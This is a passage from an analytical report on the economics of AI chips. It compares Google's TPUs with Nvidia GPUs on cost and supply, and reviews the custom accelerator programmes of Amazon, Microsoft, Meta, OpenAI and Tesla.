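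*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 also matches or beats Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens, and attributes this to both Amazon's cheap supply chain and the chip's design. Companies other than Google can avoid Nvidia's margin if their chips work well.

### MLPerf: the speed of training

InferenceX doesn't test training, but MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results. In version 6.1, published in November 2026, Nvidia was fastest on every test and the only company whose chips had results on all of them, according to Nvidia's Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system was up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the generation used in the GB300.

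Google (2026) published ten results in the same round, some with Ironwood and some with the Nvidia GPUs that it also rents out. In one test, 640 Ironwood chips took 18.02 minutes to train a model to write code through reinforcement learning (trial and error), according to a Chinese news summary (东方财富网 (2026), *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果*). The training chips spent under 3% of that time waiting for other chips to produce examples. The German hardware site Hardwareluxx summed up the round as Nvidia scaling to 10,240 GPUs while Google kept pace (Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*).

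MLPerf measures time but not cost. The 18-minute run used about 192 chip-hours, or roughly $310 at the rate Anthropic is estimated to pay. A fair comparison would need the same calculation for an Nvidia system at the price a large customer actually pays. The results do show that Ironwood can train modern models at scale, which is an assumption behind the cost estimates.

Google's cost advantage can shrink quickly. Suppose a Rubin system does twice the work of a GB300 and costs one and a half times as much per hour. Each unit of work would then cost a quarter less than on the GB300, and Ironwood's break-even utilisation would rise from 15% to 20% for Google and from 19% to about 25% for Anthropic. Google is countering Rubin with its eighth-generation TPUs, so its saving depends on releasing competitive chips on time.

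### A small test by outsiders

Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller test of both training and inference in *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*. They adapted an open Google model to write Verilog, a language for designing circuits, by training a small set of extra weights on 10,000 examples. They did this once on four TPU v5p chips and once on two Nvidia H100s. They chose set-ups with similar prices and paid Google Cloud's public rates.

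The TPUs finished in 3.34 hours and cost $56.11, while the H100 GPUs took 5.39 hours and cost $119.23. Each TPU did about 80% as much work per hour as an H100. But a TPU cost $4.20 an hour and an H100 cost $11.06, so the whole job cost 2.1 times as much on the GPUs. Google sets both hourly prices, so the test is better evidence of what Google charges than of what the chips cost to make.

The GPU run also used a slower mode of its software, without the compiler that might have sped it up. Moving the work to TPUs took the engineers about a week. The model trained on GPUs solved 70% of the test problems on the first try, compared with 64% for the model trained on TPUs. Kishnani and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two runs measured errors.

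The inference comparison used eight chips of the sixth TPU generation, Trillium, and the two H100s. The GPUs were 3% cheaper per token for short questions. The TPUs were 41% cheaper for questions of about 4,000 tokens, but only around 9% cheaper at about 8,000 tokens. The TPU software stored its key-value cache in FP8 while the GPUs used 16 bits, so the TPUs could fit twice as much of the cache in the same memory.

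Kishnani and colleagues say that TPUs were 1.82 times cheaper for training plus a day of answering questions, but their figures give that result for one hour of answering questions. For a full day, TPUs were 1.14 times cheaper.

In an earlier test, in November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's Trillium TPU gave a fifth of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that the TPU version of the software was only a couple of months old, and that the test used Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, which they say no large customer comes close to paying. Both objections are reasonable, but a small customer in 2025 would have had to use the same new software and perhaps pay the same price.

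### How many chips pay for a design?

The cost per hour leaves out most of what it takes to have a chip programme at all. A company has to pay engineers, test early versions and write a compiler before its first chip does any useful work. If F is this fixed cost, p is the cost of buying and running a merchant chip over its life, and c is the cost of making and running an equally useful chip of one's own, then buying N chips costs N × p and making them costs F + N × c. The two are equal when

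N = F ÷ (p − c)

Google doesn't publish what it spends on designing TPUs, but by the September 2026 estimates, p − c is about $0.70 an hour. A B200 costs about $1.73 an hour and Ironwood costs Google $1.03, and the two do nearly the same amount of work at the slow InferenceX setting. Over four years, the short end of the useful life Patel and colleagues give for a group of GPUs, the difference adds up to about $24,500 a chip.

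If a TPU generation cost $1 billion to develop, Google would break even after about 41,000 chips, or fewer than five full Ironwood pods. At $5 billion, it would need about 204,000. Anthropic alone agreed in 2025 to take up to a million TPUs. At a million chips, development would have to cost more than $24 billion to wipe out the saving, far more than a chip design is likely to cost.

A smaller company that needed only 20,000 chips would save about $490 million, which would not cover the cost of a $1 billion design. It would also have to pay again for each new generation, and pay for two designs if it wanted separate chips for training and inference. Selling chips to others would spread the fixed cost. A $1 billion design adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000 of them, but only $1,000 if it makes a million.

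### Did OpenAI save 30% without using a TPU?

Patel and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because Nvidia was worried that OpenAI might switch. They argue that Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI rather than lower its prices, because lower prices would have cut its gross margin and alarmed its investors.

Nvidia's investment in a customer is a discount only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares it receives. Suppose OpenAI buys $100 of Nvidia chips and Nvidia invests $30 in OpenAI. If Nvidia receives shares worth $30, OpenAI has paid the full price, partly in shares. If the shares are worth $20, the discount is $10. The 30% figure therefore depends on what the shares are worth, which is hard to know for a private company.

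It's also hard to tell how much the TPU influenced Nvidia's decision to invest. Nvidia had other reasons, such as helping a big customer pay for more GPUs and sharing in its growth. Nvidia's 75% gross margin is consistent with the idea that it kept its prices up and gave customers a discount through investment instead, but the margin would look the same if there had been no discount.

The basic logic is sound even if the number is wrong, because a buyer with a good alternative can bargain for a better price. Patel and colleagues estimate that outside customers could get Ironwood for up to 30% less than a GB200. To keep a customer, Nvidia would need to offer at most a similar saving, and probably a smaller one, because switching to TPUs takes time and engineers.

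A 30% discount would cut the cost of the B200 from $1.73 an hour to about $1.21, the same as the estimated cost of Ironwood to an outside buyer. Google's own cost of $1.03 would then be only 15% below what its rival paid, compared with 40% without the discount. The break-even volume for a $1 billion chip design would rise from about 41,000 chips to about 158,000, so fewer companies would find it worthwhile to design their own.

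Nvidia's customers can also benefit from better software. Shan and colleagues report that after Ironwood's strong results on Qwen3.5, Nvidia had a team work nights and weekends to improve its own. Nvidia's first response, using FP4, still performed much worse per dollar than Ironwood across most of the range, but Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could regain a slight lead in that format. Any improvement Nvidia releases would make the GPUs that Google's rivals already own cheaper to use, and Google would earn nothing from it.

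## Does designing its own chips free Google from shortages?

Cheaper chips help Google only if it can get enough of them, and in 2026 it couldn't. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said in April that Google was "compute constrained" and that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it had met demand (*2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). Because Google designs the TPU, it doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to supply the chips that train Gemini, but it still faces shortages of factory capacity, memory and electricity, and it competes with Nvidia for all three.

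### Nvidia's queue

When GPUs are scarce, Nvidia decides who gets them first. Patel and colleagues say that other big cloud companies still need the favour of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while Google has more control over its supply. Nvidia has also invested in smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which gives them a reason to avoid its competitors' hardware. Patel and colleagues expected more of these companies to have to choose between hosting TPUs and securing Nvidia's newest systems. Google can train Gemini without worrying about losing access to those systems.

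Google still buys from Nvidia, though. In April, Pichai called Nvidia's GPUs "a core part" of Google's range of accelerators and said Google would be among the first to offer the new Vera Rubin racks. In July, he said Google was using both TPUs and GPUs to run its own models for cloud customers, according to AllMind's transcript of the investor call.

Google depends on the same TSMC production and packaging lines, the company's most advanced, as Nvidia and other AI chipmakers. Those lines were so busy that these chipmakers were also still short of chips in July, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026).

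### Production and packaging at TSMC

TSMC makes processors on silicon discs called wafers, using manufacturing processes such as 3nm and 2nm. It then packages the processors with HBM using a method called CoWoS. A shortage at either step delays finished chips.

TSMC's capacity for both advanced chip fabrication and CoWoS packaging was short in September 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple still had most of the advanced capacity. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

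TSMC is adding packaging lines quickly. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. The bank Mizuho raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) reports market talk of 200,000 or more for 2027 and says the machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. A line that TSMC orders in the autumn therefore can't add capacity until the following summer. TSMC was also considering a 20% price rise for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

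If TSMC packages 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, it will package 2.4 million that year. MediaTek may book 150,000 wafers for TPUs by then, which would be about 6% of the total if the figure is for a full year. Broadcom's TPU orders would add to that share.

Companies' shares of chipmaking and packaging capacity can change. Amazon's chip unit gained 3nm capacity in 2026 after Amazon sent more chip designs to be made. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Some customers are turning to other packaging companies such as Amkor and UMC, or to Intel, which has its own method called EMIB. Switching methods requires redesigning the package. Google can choose to do that for a TPU, while a company that buys Nvidia's GPUs has to take the package Nvidia chose.

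Google can also design its chips to get more computing power from each wafer. Patel and colleagues note that Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, used the same manufacturing process as the v5p and about the same area of silicon. Google made the multiplication grids four times as large, and the chip's peak speed doubled while its power use fell. Nvidia's engineers look for the same kind of gains, so better design helps Google keep up more than it helps Google escape the shortage.

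### Memory

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has blamed part of the compute shortage on "a few suppliers of a few key components", according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. The most commonly mentioned component is HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The shortage also affects companies outside the AI accelerator business. Intel said a lack of packaging, memory and other parts limited its shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

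Google decides how much of this memory each TPU uses. Trillium had only two stacks of HBM, while Nvidia's H100 had five and the H200 six. That saved scarce memory, but Patel and colleagues say it made the chip painful for beginners to use, because they had to divide their models carefully across many chips.

Google has since increased the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on its chips, because large models need it. The 8i has 50% more HBM than Ironwood, and the 8i Max has twice as much as the 8i. Google therefore depends more on the three HBM suppliers, even if it orders no more chips than before.

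### More design partners, but the same factory

The Next Web lists Marvell with Broadcom and MediaTek in the supply chain for Google's inference chips. It calls the arrangement a hedge, but one that had not yet supplied enough chips to meet demand. Marvell's role is less clear than the other two companies' roles.

With several partners, Google has more engineers and can bargain over each one's margin. A delay at one partner also no longer holds up every TPU. But TSMC makes the chips whichever partner lays them out, so a new partner adds wafers only if TSMC gives it capacity that Google wouldn't otherwise have had. MediaTek's separate booking might add such capacity, or it might replace wafers that Broadcom would have ordered.

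### Power and buildings

A million Ironwood chips, the number Anthropic agreed to take in 2025, need more than a gigawatt of power. A gigawatt would supply about 800,000 American homes, going by a comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Patel and colleagues judged in November 2025 that power was Google's main bottleneck, ahead of chips. They blamed paperwork as much as the grid. Google needs a master agreement with each new data-centre company, which they say often took up to three years to negotiate and sign. Other cloud companies had moved faster to rent space. This is one research firm's estimate, but in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Pichai also listed power first among Google's constraints, followed by land and the supply chain.

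Google gets around its own slow contracts by using sites where former cryptocurrency miners such as TeraWulf already had grid connections. A small cloud company, Fluidstack, rents the space from them and runs TPUs there, and Google promises to pay the rent if Fluidstack can't. Without that promise, the owners would struggle to borrow. The leases run for 15 years or more and take about eight years to pay back, but AI chips earn money for only four or five.

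*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had given $98.5 billion of such guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment by the end of September 2026. It had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started. This is a big change from February, when its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that Alphabet built most of its data centres itself.

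Google can also put TPUs in buildings that its customers or their suppliers control. Oracle and Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, will both offer them, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Pichai said in July that Google was doing more of this to keep its available compute for its own models and services. These TPUs don't use Google's electricity, but they still use its partners' wafers and HBM. This arrangement helps most when buildings are scarcer than chips, and less when TSMC's output is the limit.

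### What Alphabet spends

Alphabet's capital spending (capex), which covers long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings, was $91.4 billion in 2025. The company raised its plan for 2026 twice during the year, to more than double that amount.

| Investor call | Capex in the latest quarter | Plan for 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $27.9 billion | $175–185 billion | First plan for the year |
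| April 2026 | $35.7 billion | $180–190 billion | Purchase of Intersect, an energy and data-centre developer |
| July 2026 | $44.9 billion | $195–205 billion | Faster delivery of capacity |
| October 2026 | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | No change |

About 60% of Alphabet's spending on computing infrastructure goes on servers, including TPU, GPU and ordinary servers, and the rest on data centres and networks. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan. Its spending exceeded the cash from its business in the second and third quarters, and in the third it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

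The July increase is a sign that some of the bottlenecks had eased, since capacity was arriving sooner than Alphabet had planned. But Ashkenazi told investors on the same call that demand was still growing faster than supply. More money couldn't have closed the gap in 2026 because, as Pichai had explained in February, Google's progress that year depended on what it had done in earlier years.

### Can other companies' orders win Google more factory space?

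Google has to commit to chips well before it knows how many it will need. Alphabet's purchase commitments were $924.4 billion at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capex for the year, although they also cover electricity and video rights. TSMC and the memory makers risk being left with the cost of a new production line if orders disappear. A customer that signs a binding contract or pays in advance takes on some of that risk, so suppliers have good reason to serve it first.

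Selling TPUs could strengthen Google's position in a shortage. If Anthropic and Meta commit to TPUs, Google and Broadcom can order more chips than Google's own needs justify, with less risk that nobody will want them. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues saw forecasts of 2026 TPU orders rise sharply in the supply chain, which they attribute to Google's plan to sell systems to outside customers.

A larger order doesn't necessarily mean more chips for Google itself. Suppose TSMC can package 100 units, Google orders 20 for its own use and other chip companies order 100. If TSMC cuts every order by the same proportion, Google gets 16.7 units. Now suppose Google orders another 20 for outside customers:

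- TPUs as a whole get 28.6 units, so the TPU's share of the factory rises.
- If Google splits them evenly with its customers, it keeps 14.3, fewer than before.
- If Google serves itself first, it gets all 20 that it wanted and its customers get 8.6.
- If the extra orders persuade TSMC to expand by more than a sixth, Google gains even with an even split.

So Google benefits if it has first claim on the chips or if the orders lead TSMC to build more. There is some evidence for both. Pichai has said Google allocates TPUs first to what it needs to compete in frontier AI. TSMC is doubling its packaging capacity, though orders from Nvidia and other customers are also driving that expansion. Amazon's gain in 3nm capacity shows that a customer with more designs to make can get more capacity.

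Google probably has less say over chips that Broadcom sells directly to customers. Patel and colleagues estimated that Broadcom would sell 400,000 of Anthropic's first million Ironwoods this way, for about $10 billion, and identified Anthropic as the fourth big customer Broadcom mentioned to investors in 2025. Anthropic has since signed $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, according to Parekh. Those commitments give Broadcom a strong case for more capacity at TSMC, but that capacity would be for Anthropic.

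When an analyst asked in April why Google sold TPUs, Pichai said that the sales helped it get "more economies of scale" and invest in the next generation. He didn't say that they won it a better place at TSMC. Alphabet also had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, so suppliers had little reason to doubt that it could pay for large orders of its own. Outside customers matter more for letting Google order chips that it wouldn't want to pay for alone. Google builds many of these systems before it delivers them, which Ashkenazi gave as a reason for the growth in Alphabet's inventory, from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

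### Renting GPUs from SpaceX

In June 2026 Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had spare capacity in its Colossus data centres. Google will pay $920 million a month for what it called bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. The contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and would cost about $30 billion in full. SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver. If it missed that date, Google could cancel after a grace period or take fewer GPUs for a lower fee, according to WinBuzzer's *Google Taps SpaceX for $920M Monthly AI Compute Deal* (2026).

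The price comes to about $11.50 an hour for each GPU, including the processors and memory that go with it. That is close to Google Cloud's public price of $11.06 for an H100, and about eleven times SemiAnalysis's latest estimate of what an Ironwood chip costs Google to run. Google probably would not pay that much if it could have had more TPUs running by October. SpaceX's GPUs were attractive because they came with a building and electricity.

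The 110,000 GPUs add at least 7% to the compute that Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025, so TPUs still supply most of its compute. From October the rent will be about $2.8 billion a quarter, equal to 9% of Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue. Ashkenazi warned investors in July that renting outside capacity would put modest pressure on margins while Google built more of its own.

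Anthropic, which designs no chips, had agreed a few weeks earlier to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $5.30 an hour per GPU, less than half what Google pays, though the two contracts may cover different models of GPU.

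## Have other companies succeeded with their own chips?

Amazon has come closest to repeating what Google did with the TPU. Its Trainium chips help train Claude, Anthropic's frontier model, and in late 2026 they beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost in SemiAnalysis's tests. Microsoft and Meta have working chips that do narrower jobs. OpenAI's first chip was only due to reach data centres at the end of 2026, and Tesla closed its Dojo project in 2025. Huawei also designs its own accelerators, but US export controls shape its market so strongly that it is a poor comparison for Google.

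### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, the year Google put its first TPU into service. Annapurna announced an inference chip, Inferentia, in 2018 and a training chip, Trainium, in 2020. Customers could rent Trainium from 2022, but most large developers kept using Nvidia's GPUs. Trainium2 followed in December 2024. At that point SemiAnalysis still described Amazon as "on a path" to competitive chips (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, 2026).

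Trainium did better once Anthropic adopted it. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic made Amazon its main training partner. Anthropic's engineers wrote low-level code for the chip and contributed to Amazon's software for it. In December 2024 Amazon announced Project Rainier, a group of data centres for Anthropic whose largest site is in Indiana. Rainier opened in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and Amazon expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of that year.

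A Trainium2 chip has about two-thirds of the peak speed of an H100, so 500,000 of them match roughly 330,000 H100s, or about 15 full Ironwood pods. Amazon said this was more than five times the compute Anthropic had used to train its earlier models.

Amazon says Anthropic uses Rainier to build and run Claude. Anthropic also trains Claude on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so only part of the credit for Claude goes to Trainium. Amazon trained its own Nova models on a mix of Trainium and Nvidia chips.

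The third generation, Trainium3, came out in December 2025. It peaks at about 2,500 trillion operations a second in FP8, half as many as a GB300 GPU, so its main advantage over that GPU, like Ironwood's, is that it is cheaper. SemiAnalysis has nicknamed it the "Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's range of low-priced household goods.

Amazon now plans to follow Google in selling chips to outsiders. In December 2025 it moved Annapurna out of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), into a separate organisation with its own profit and loss account. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors the following summer there was a "real chance" of Trainium sales to data centres Amazon doesn't run, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). He confirmed the plan in October, and *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) gives TSMC capacity as a reason. The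 chips should go on sale in late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026). Amazon hasn't announced a price or named a customer.

The $25 billion in the first of those headlines is the annualized revenue of Amazon's whole custom chip business. Trainium's share is smaller because that business also includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor.

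### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. The company intended the chip to run its Copilot assistant and OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and to do some training, according to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*. The Information reported in June 2025 that mass production of the chip's successor had slipped by at least six months, into 2026, because of design changes, too few staff and high turnover.

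Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026. In *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026), two Microsoft executives call it the company's first system built specifically for inference, so Microsoft had narrowed its aim since 2023. The company says it had AI models running on Maia 200 within days of receiving the first packaged chips. By October, the chip was running OpenAI's models, Microsoft's own and open models in the United States, Europe and Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026).

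Microsoft doesn't publish a count of its Maia chips. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's and Meta's custom chips out of its estimates of who owns the world's compute, and says both companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. Most of Microsoft's inference still ran on Nvidia GPUs in October 2026, according to a news item on Sina Finance.

Microsoft intends to change that with Maia 300. It may deploy more than a million of the chips in 2027, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026). A rack of 96 chips uses about 167 kilowatts, so a million chips would need about 1.7 gigawatts. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, the same as Nvidia's Rubin, but reads it about 20% more slowly, according to *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026).

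Microsoft says Maia 300 does 40% more work per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that engineers outside the company have questioned that figure. One problem is that Microsoft didn't name the systems. If it meant Nvidia's Blackwell, the newer Rubin could erase the lead before many Maia 300 chips are in service. More encouragingly for Microsoft, Anthropic was reportedly in talks to rent Maia chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

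### Meta's MTIA

Meta had the kind of work that first justified the TPU long before chatbots became popular. Its recommendation models choose posts, videos and advertisements for billions of people. But it struggled to build its own chip. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had dropped an early inference chip after a small trial and then, in 2022, ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs.

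Meta's chip programme partly recovered. In March 2026, Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) chips, mostly to run recommendation models. But Paul, Cherney and Nellis of Reuters write in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (2026) that the effort has "floundered" since its launch more than half a decade ago.

Meta's first chip optimised for training, MTIA 300, shows why success with recommendation models doesn't carry over easily to language models, which need much more arithmetic. In *MTIA 300* (2026), Krishnamurthy and Bland of Meta explain that more than 99% of a recommendation model's weights can sit in large tables with entries for things like users and videos. Hundreds of chips share these tables and exchange data constantly, so communication limits the speed. Meta therefore built network connections into the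 chip's package and added 16 small engines that handle only communication. In Meta's test, heavy communication slowed the chip's arithmetic by less than 0.5%.

Meta announced the MTIA 300 together with three successors, the 400, 450 and 500, and plans to launch a chip about every six months through 2027. The 400 will handle both recommendation and generative AI, while the 450 and 500 are for generative AI inference. None of the four is mainly for training language models.

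One of the four Meta accelerators, code-named Iris, passed its tests in six weeks with no major faults and was due to enter production in September 2026. A new accelerator takes so long to design that Meta must have worked on the four largely in parallel, which leaves it little chance to learn from one before finishing the next.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom agreed in October 2025 to build 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. Because the first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference only, OpenAI will still need other companies' chips to train its models.

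It's too early to judge Jalapeño. OpenAI has never made a chip before, but its partner Broadcom has long experience with TPUs and also helps Meta with MTIA. If the first generation works well, that would suggest a newcomer can hire much of the experience that Google took a decade to build.

### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla had already succeeded with one AI chip when it began Dojo, a supercomputer intended to train its driver-assistance software on video recorded by its cars. Since 2019 the cars had carried a Tesla-designed processor to run that software. Tesla presented Dojo's D1 chip in August 2021, and in July 2023 Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the company would spend more than $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024.

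In practice Tesla relied on Nvidia. Musk said in 2024 that Dojo would provide the equivalent of about 8,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of the year. In the same period Tesla installed about 50,000 H100s at its factory in Texas, about six times as much compute.

Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, after about 20 of its members had left to start their own company. Musk called the second-generation design "an evolutionary dead end" and said Tesla would concentrate on AI5 and AI6, the next chips for its cars and robots, which could also do some training. In January 2026 he said work on a third Dojo would restart.

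### The five programmes compared

| Programme | What the company planned | What it delivered | Chips in use | Frontier model trained on them? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | A cheaper chip for training, announced in 2020 | Three generations, in 2022, 2024 and 2025 | Nearly 500,000 at Rainier in October 2025; over a million expected by that December | Yes: Claude, alongside TPUs and GPUs | Competitive on cost; outside sales planned for late 2027 |
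| Microsoft Maia | A chip for Copilot and OpenAI's models, plus some training, announced in 2023 | Maia 100, then Maia 200 in 2026 after a delay | No published figure; far fewer than Google or Amazon | None known | Runs some products; over a million Maia 300s possible in 2027 |
| Meta MTIA | Chips for recommendation models, later for generative AI | Inference chips, then a first chip optimised for training in 2026 | Hundreds of thousands by March 2026, according to Meta | None known | A new chip planned every six months through 2027 |
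| OpenAI Jalapeño | 10 gigawatts of accelerators from 2026 to 2029 | First chip unveiled in June 2026 | First ones due by the end of 2026 | No; for inference only | Too early to judge |
| Tesla Dojo | A supercomputer for training on driving video, presented in 2021 | A small system using the first chip | About 8,000 H100e planned for the end of 2024 | No | Closed in 2025; restart announced in 2026 |

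Lists of companies with their own chips can make the gap with Google look smaller than it is. For instance, OpenAI had no chip in service in mid-2026, but IEEE ComSoc says that OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had each closed the gap with Google on chips, power and models by then.

### Why Google and Amazon did better

One explanation is that companies improve with practice. Google has designed eight generations of TPU, and SemiAnalysis's opinion of Amazon's Trainium rose with each version, from a promising design in 2024 to a proven one in 2026. Amazon's record is good evidence because the same design group improved over time. But success also leads to more practice, because companies keep funding projects that are going well. Tesla gave up on Dojo with only one generation in service, so the project's short history is partly a result of its failure. Meta has worked on chips for more than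 five years and still has much less to show than Amazon, so time alone isn't enough.

A large and steady internal workload seems to matter less than Google's history suggests. Google had Search, advertising and translation to run, so it could be sure of using any inference chip that worked. Meta had a similar advantage in recommendations and Tesla had a constant supply of driving video, yet neither has trained a frontier model on its own chips. Amazon had less work of this kind, and its big opportunity came from an outside customer. A steady workload helps a company put a chip to use, as Meta has done, but Google is the only evidence that it leads to a chip for frontier training.

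Google's chips work well in large part because of its compiler, XLA, and Anthropic employs people who can do similar work on Trainium. Microsoft's delay also fits this explanation, since The Information blamed it partly on staffing. But none of the companies publishes how many compiler engineers it employs, so we can't compare the size of their compiler teams.

Software is also hard for companies that buy GPUs. Paul and colleagues quote an internal Meta memo that says adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". A company with too few software engineers would therefore have trouble with Nvidia's chips as well, though Nvidia and its other customers would do more of the software work.

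A demanding first customer is a stronger explanation, because both successes had one. Google's own AI researchers pushed the TPU towards large models, and Anthropic did the same for Trainium. Each customer needed the chip to train frontier models and had engineers who could find and fix its faults. Neither had a free choice, though, because Google's researchers work for the company that makes the TPU, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before Rainier opened. These cases suggest that a chip programme needs an expert user with a strong reason to persist.

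Microsoft had OpenAI, the most obvious demanding customer, as a close partner from 2019, but that wasn't enough to make Maia a training chip. OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's Maia 200, though OpenAI went on to design its own inference chip with Broadcom.

The programmes differ most clearly in volume. Google and Amazon make far more custom chips than the others, and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, claimed in September 2026 that Google's TPU business was more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's. High volume helps a programme succeed by spreading the design cost over more chips, as the break-even calculation for the TPU shows, and by giving engineers more faults to learn from. But it also results from success, since companies order more of a chip that works. Microsoft's plan for Maia 300 will help to distinguish cause from effect, because it commits to very large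 numbers before the chip has been shown to work.

There are so few programmes, and most of these advantages occur together at Google and Amazon, that we can't tell how much each contributes. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is inside Amazon, where Trainium improved after both a new generation and Anthropic's arrival, but those two changes came at almost the same time.

### The projects that disappeared

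Judging custom chips by the TPU alone leads to survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from successes while overlooking failures. People write about the TPU because it worked. Even these five programmes are a biased sample, since all of them got far enough for the company to announce a chip. Outsiders don't know how many designs Google, Amazon or their rivals cancelled before that stage.

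Promising designs from chip start-ups often fail to find a market. Intel bought Nervana, which made chips for training neural networks, in 2016. It stopped developing Nervana's chips in early 2020, weeks after paying about $2 billion for another start-up, Habana Labs. Habana's Gaudi accelerators then missed Intel's modest sales target of $500 million for 2024. SoftBank bought Graphcore, a British company valued at $2.8 billion in 2020, for reportedly about $600 million in 2024, less than Graphcore had raised.

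Some start-ups fared better. Nvidia paid a reported $20 billion in late 2025 to license technology from Groq and hire its leaders, and Amazon has agreed to put inference chips from Cerebras in its data centres. Start-ups also have a harder task than Google did, because they must persuade outside customers to buy a new chip and rewrite their software for it, while Google only had to persuade its own teams. Their failure rate therefore probably overstates the risk for a large company that builds a chip for its own use.

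Any verdict also depends on when it is made. In 2023 Trainium would have looked like a failure and Dojo like an ambitious project entering production. By 2025 their positions had reversed. Maia and MTIA may look much better or much worse by the end of 2027.

The risk of failure raises the number of chips a company needs to break even. A $1 billion design that is certain to work breaks even at about 41,000 chips. If a design has a probability q of being good enough to use, the company needs 41,000 ÷ q chips on average to recover what it spends, which is 82,000 if half of all designs work and about 163,000 if only a quarter do.

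A company whose chip fails is also short of compute until it can buy chips from someone else. Meta and Tesla both turned to Nvidia and could get the GPUs they needed within a year or two. Getting chips from another company takes longer and costs more during a shortage, as Google found when it rented GPUs from SpaceX.

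## Who can get TPUs outside Google, and what do they gain and risk?

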